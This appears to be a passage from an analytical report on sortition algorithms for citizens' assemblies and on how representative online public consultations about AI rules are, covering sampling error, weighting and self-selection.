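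Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, trace the problem to LEXIMIN's concern with low chances alone. An algorithm that only minimises the highest chance resists lying well but often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Their alternative, GOLDILOCKS, makes the following sum as small as possible:

(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance)

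In the example, GOLDILOCKS would give the liar about a 36 percent chance of selection. He still gains, but by much less. The non-graduate women lose out, with each one's chance dropping from 14 to 9 percent.

The compromise sacrificed less on real data. In seven of nine pools, GOLDILOCKS came within 10 percent of both the best possible lowest chance and the best possible highest chance. This result is a little less impressive because in four of those seven pools, the quotas made at least one person certain to be selected, so the highest chance was 100 percent under any algorithm. But GOLDILOCKS also stayed close to both limits when the researchers removed some of the quotas.

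How often people lie is unclear. Baharav and Flanigan have only anecdotes from organisers, who say that people who lie usually act alone and claim to belong to a more marginalised group, especially when the claim is hard to check.

### Panels that tie people's fates together

Equal individual chances of selection do little to determine who serves with whom. In the eight-person example, LEXIMIN's four panels always seat each graduate woman with the same man and never with the other two. Other lotteries would also give everyone a 25 percent chance, and LEXIMIN's goal does not specify which one it uses. In general, LEXIMIN needs at most one more panel than there are people in the pool, which is a tiny fraction of the panels available.

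De Azevedo and Gölz removed one set of quotas at a time, such as those for age, and checked how often the resulting panels still met the removed quotas. In many cases, none of the panels in LEXIMIN's lottery did. This matters because every assembly leaves some relevant traits without quotas.

Maximum-entropy selection makes the lottery as random as the quotas allow by giving every valid panel the same chance. It is equivalent to drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas, but uses a much faster calculation. This equivalence makes it much easier to explain than LEXIMIN. The algorithm handled 78 of 86 real cases within a 20-minute limit. The other eight, including "obf", all had quotas on at least eight features.

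The drawback is that chances of selection are less equal, as with the 30 and 10 percent in the eight-person example. Across 47 real pools, the lowest chance averaged 3.4 percent under maximum-entropy selection, 8.0 percent under LEXIMIN and 2.1 percent under LEGACY. The gaps between the medians were proportionally wider, at 0.8, 5.2 and 0.1 percent respectively.

De Azevedo and Gölz also offer a version that keeps each person's chance of selection under LEXIMIN but otherwise makes the lottery as random as possible. In the eight-person example, it would give each of the nine mixed pairs a chance of one in twelve and the remaining pair one in four. LEGACY happens to produce the same lottery here. On real pools, the panels were almost as varied as under pure maximum-entropy selection. This looks like the best option where it works, but it is slow, and the researchers solved only 48 of the 86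 cases.

### Members who drop out

All these algorithms assume that the people selected will turn up. Organisers usually keep alternates in reserve, and *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* describes a way to choose them. The method uses data from past assemblies to estimate how likely each member is to drop out. It then picks the alternates who should keep the panel closest to its quotas on average. In tests on real data, the method gave better representation than existing practice and needed fewer alternates.

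The method has two weaknesses, according to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*. It treats dropouts as independent of one another, although bad weather or a communication failure could keep many members away at once. It also doesn't consider whether people have equal chances of selection, and often makes some people's selection certain.

The newer approach chooses a panel that can withstand dropouts without separate alternates. Organisers set a minimum and maximum selection probability and decide how much error to allow for in their dropout estimates. The algorithm then simulates a repeated game against an opponent that looks for the most damaging pattern of dropouts within that margin of error, including patterns in which many people leave together. After many rounds, it sets a selection probability for each person and draws the panel using these probabilities. It treats the quotas as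 targets, which the panel may miss slightly.

In experiments on real data, planning for much more dropout than occurred tended to do more harm than planning for too little. Narrowing the permitted range of selection probabilities also increased the panel's expected distance from its quotas, roughly in proportion to the narrowing.

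## Can a thousand online participants speak for a public on AI?

Selection algorithms matter when organisers have more volunteers than seats, but online consultations on AI usually hold no lottery. Instead, many organisers ask a survey company to find about a thousand people who fit certain quotas. The company draws them from an opt-in panel, a standing list of people who signed up to take online surveys. As with volunteers for a citizens' assembly, nobody knows how likely any given person was to be included.

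Suppose most participants want chatbots to follow some rule. To conclude that the public wants this rule, and that AI companies should therefore adopt it, one has to accept five premises:

- The sample is large enough.
- It matches the public on the features that the organisers measured.
- Within each group, participants think like people who did not take part.
- The process draws out considered views.
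- Resembling the public gives participants the authority to speak for it.

### What three organisers claimed

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public input into AI, asked 1,002 US adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", or list of principles, and trained a language model on it.

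OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each. OpenAI also had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time.

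Global Dialogues surveys about 1,000 people per round across 50 to 70 countries. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, the project recruits participants through Prolific, an opt-in panel, and brings them together on Remesh, a platform for large online discussions. The Collective Intelligence Project makes the boldest claim of the three organisers in *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025.

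| Consultation | Claim | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | "Representative sample" of US adults | Not globally representative, and no strong claim to express "the will of the U.S. public as a whole" |
| OpenAI's 2025 exercise | People worldwide "largely agree with the Spec" | Small sample, selection bias from the English requirement, and possibly too little legitimacy |
| Global Dialogues | "The world's most representative signal of what people actually want from AI systems" | None in the 2025 review |

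### Is a thousand people enough?

OpenAI lists its sample's small size relative to the global population as a limitation, but the margin of error hardly depends on population size. A thousand randomly chosen people would give a margin of about 3 points whether they were drawn from one country or the whole world.

The margin grows when fewer people answer each question, or when organisers break the results down by country. In the 2023 exercise, participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements passed moderation. Each statement therefore received at most 139 votes on average, which would give a margin of about 8 points even for a random sample. A Global Dialogues round has about 17 people per country, and the margin for 17 random people is 24 points. By contrast, the UN Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* interviewed about 1,000 people in each of several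 countries, including South Africa and Tunisia, mostly by calling random phone numbers.

Companies can also afford much larger samples. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans from the online panel of the polling company YouGov, reported a margin of error of 0.6 points, and called the survey "nationally representative". The sample is large enough but, as with assemblies, a larger sample does not correct self-selection.

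### How closely the samples match the public

The 2023 sample was not matched on race because the survey company's tools did not track it. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population but supplied a third of the participants in OpenAI's exercise. Global Dialogues makes the strongest claim to represent the world, and a researcher at one of its organisers has measured how well it does so.

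*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) defines its index as one minus total variation distance, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. Hadfield gives an address at the Collective Intelligence Project, and the software behind the paper (Hadfield and Konya, 2025) also credits Andrew Konya of Remesh. Neither Hadfield nor Konya is independent of Global Dialogues, and both had reason to hope for high scores, which makes the low scores below more credible.

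Across seven rounds, Global Dialogues averaged scores of 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent and 0.60 for country. For country, gender and age combined, it averaged only 0.34, which is "poor" on Hadfield's scale. Because there are 2,699 combinations and only about 1,000 participants, even the best possible allocation would score about 0.79. For country combined with urban or rural residence, the best possible score is 0.95, but the dialogues averaged 0.42, largely because online surveys reach few rural people.

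Organisers can partly correct such imbalances by weighting. If half the population is rural but only 100 of 1,000 participants are, each rural participant's answer counts five times. The weighted result then depends heavily on those 100 people, so it is less precise. Effective sample size expresses this loss as the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise:

effective sample size = participants ÷ Σ (population share² ÷ sample share)

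In the rural example, the effective sample size is 360, and the margin of error rises from 3 to 5 points. Overrepresentation reduces the effective sample size less. If a group with 10 percent of the population supplied half the sample, the index would also be 0.6, but the effective sample size would be 610.

Hadfield therefore recommends reporting both measures. His comparison with the World Values Survey, a long-running international study that selects people at random, shows how far the two can differ. The index and effective sample size in the table are for country, gender and age combined.

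| Average per round | Global Dialogues | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,075 | 57,600 |
| Countries | 59 | 40 |
| Index | 0.34 | 0.195 |
| Effective sample size | 189 | 5,695 |
| Margin of error | 7 points | 1.3 points |

Global Dialogues scores higher on the index because it includes more countries, but its weighted results are much less precise. When Hadfield weights by country and urban or rural residence instead, its effective sample size falls to about 96, for a margin of error of 10 points. Even these margins understate the uncertainty, because they leave out people in categories where nobody took part and assume that the participants in each category were randomly selected from it.

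The claim to be the "most representative signal" is therefore defensible only in a narrow sense. Global Dialogues includes more countries than many surveys, and it has had few direct competitors. Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardised global data on attitudes to AI exist yet. Gallup is now collecting such data in more than 140 countries through its 2026 World Poll, so outsiders will soon be able to compare the dialogues with it.

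### Do participants think like everyone else?

Like quotas, weighting cannot correct for differences between participants and non-participants within the same group. Hadfield acknowledges that a sample with a high score can still give biased results for this reason.

*Cross-Nationally, Non-Probability Web Surveys Demonstrate Poorer Demographic Coverage* compares a 2020–2021 web survey, which filled quotas from opt-in panels, with face-to-face interviews from the World Values Survey in nine countries, including Brazil, China, Germany and the United Kingdom. Web respondents were more accepting of gender equality, abortion and homosexuality, with gaps of up to 20 to 30 percentage points. They were also less religious, less proud of their country and less satisfied with life. These differences persisted after the researchers adjusted for demographics and restricted the face-to-face sample to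 internet users.

Some of the gap may have other causes. People may give an interviewer the answer that seems more respectable, and the surveys took place at different times, the web survey during the pandemic. But even if selection explained only a third of a 20-point gap, it would produce an error of almost 7 points, more than twice the margin of error for a random sample of 1,000 people.

Organisers cannot apply a standard correction for the bias, because its direction varies. *The Price of Convenience* (Jost, 2026) cites research in which panel members were more conservative than people interviewed face to face, and other comparisons in which this pattern did not appear.

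Self-selection may especially distort surveys of attitudes to AI, since people who take part in online surveys are already comfortable with some technology. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public input. Some found that online recruits were more optimistic about AI, and that optimistic people were more supportive of how AI models behaved. Most teams also struggled to reach people with little access to digital technology.

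The 2023 exercise made this problem worse by screening out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the exercise, the organisers invited only people who said they had recently discussed the subject with friends or family and read news articles about it. They did this because participants in unscreened pilots were confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening would not bias the sample too much, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. That figure is weak support because it leaves out 42 percent of the public, and many people who have heard of ChatGPT have never discussed it or read about it.

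Anthropic's 2026 survey suggests how much such a filter could skew results. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 percent worried about job losses from AI, compared with 70 percent of those who did not use it at all. If the excluded 42 percent of the public differed from everyone else by the same 16 points on some question, even a perfect sample of the remaining 58 percent would be almost 7 points off the figure for the whole public.

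Defenders can reply that random recruitment also loses most people. Pew Research Center selects its American panel at random, but the cumulative response rate for one 2025 survey was 3 percent, counting people who refused to join the panel or later left. Pew's published margin of 1.9 points therefore also leaves out a possible source of error. Random selection still reduces self-selection, because the invitations reach people who would never have signed up for a survey website, but some self-selection remains.

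A newer problem is that some participants may be AI agents, which can complete surveys for much less than it costs to pay a person. Jost, citing a 2025 paper by the political scientist Sean Westwood, warns that current detection methods are effectively obsolete. If one participant in ten were an AI agent that agreed with every statement, a statement that half the humans supported would appear to have 55 percent support. Human participants also use AI to help write their answers. This is especially concerning when consultations ask people to propose rules for chatbots, because a company could mistake a chatbot's suggestions for the public's.

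### How considered the views are

In the 2023 exercise, participants voted on an average of 34 statements each but did not discuss them with one another. Anthropic's blog post calls this an "online deliberation process", but Huang and colleagues list deliberation between participants as a possible improvement. OpenAI's participants also worked alone, and the company acknowledges that they did not have to weigh one principle against another. For example, someone might favour fewer limits on erotica without having considered children's safety.

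The Collective Intelligence Project makes the stronger claim that Global Dialogues surfaces "considered judgments after exposure to tradeoffs, disagreement, and collective reasoning". Participants see and respond to one another's views, but sessions last only 15 to 60 minutes.

Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* describes how Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, brought together 29 randomly selected residents in spring 2026. They each spent about 40 hours on recommendations for the county administration's use of AI. Together that is about 1,160 hours, only slightly more than a Global Dialogues round in which 1,000 people each spend an hour. The assembly gave its members far more time to learn and change their minds, but even a purely random group of 29 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

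Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford tries to combine the two approaches. In November 2025 it ran a forum on AI agents for six companies, which Stanford lists as Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports a "representative sample" of 503 people from India and the United States.

A month earlier, the lab had held a deliberative poll on AI regulation, with 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the organisers compared the results with control groups. This is important because it helps to separate the effect of deliberation from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway. Several of OpenAI's grant teams found that public opinion on their questions changed often, even from day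 to day.

### Who decides what to do with the answers

Participants in these consultations, like members of citizens' assemblies, do not gain the authority to speak for the public merely by resembling it. They also could not make the companies follow their advice.

The organisers also made many decisions after the participants had finished. In the 2023 exercise, the Collective Intelligence Project removed statements it judged irrelevant, duplicate or hateful. The researchers then kept the most widely supported statements until they had 95 separate ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic claimed in a policy memo that the method increases "representation, accountability, and transparency". The transparency claim is well founded, since the organisers published the data and explained their choices, but the accountability claim is much weaker because participants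 could not overrule those choices.

OpenAI's researchers turned participants' rankings into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that its staff still approve all final changes and that public input is one of several sources of ideas.

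Companies may have good reasons to keep the power to make the final decision. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that participants could not see from individual prompts, such as the risk that a more permissive rule would enable mass manipulation. But Anthropic's 2026 survey found that only 15 percent of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. A consultation that leaves the final decision to the company is unlikely to satisfy the other 85 percent.

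Some consultations draw on participants' expertise, which they can offer without claiming to represent the public. In 2026, Anthropic sought advice on Claude's values from philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others whose work bears on the subject.

### What these samples can still show

Many uses of a consultation do not require all five premises. For example, a company can use one to find ideas its staff have missed, and those ideas can be useful whatever share of the public supports them. Only about half the concepts in the 2023 public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine social categories tested.

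Consultations can also reveal disagreements. Participants in the 2023 exercise split into two groups based on their votes, and statements that put the common good ahead of individual liberty, or liberty ahead of the common good, did not win support from both groups. In OpenAI's exercise, disagreements with the Model Spec clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A skewed sample can show that such disagreements exist, even if it misstates how many people are on each side.

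The 2023 organisers chose a scoring rule that makes the size of each group less important. They multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other group that agreed, and the cut-off worked out at 0.723. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 70 percent in the other would score 0.665 and fail, even if the first group were four times as large and overall support were 90 percent. This protects minorities who are underrepresented in the sample if enough of them take part to form a group, but it doesn't protect people who are missing from the sample altogether.

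Opt-in samples are often suitable for experiments too. If organisers randomly show participants different versions of a policy, the groups have the same skew, so a comparison between them can still be fair. *Polling Across Borders* tested two commercial survey platforms in six countries. Both overrepresented graduates, but they gave broadly consistent estimates of how information about corruption affected people's political judgments. Because the platforms could share a bias, the stronger evidence comes from Brazil, where the estimates were also close to those from earlier research with a random sample. Such results apply to the wider public only if the effect does not depend much on the traits that distinguish panel members from everyone else.

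Organisers can also limit their claims to the people who took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, and acknowledges that they are probably more enthusiastic about new technology than most people. It originally stated that "67% of people view AI positively" around the world, but Anthropic changed "people" to "interviewees" the next day.
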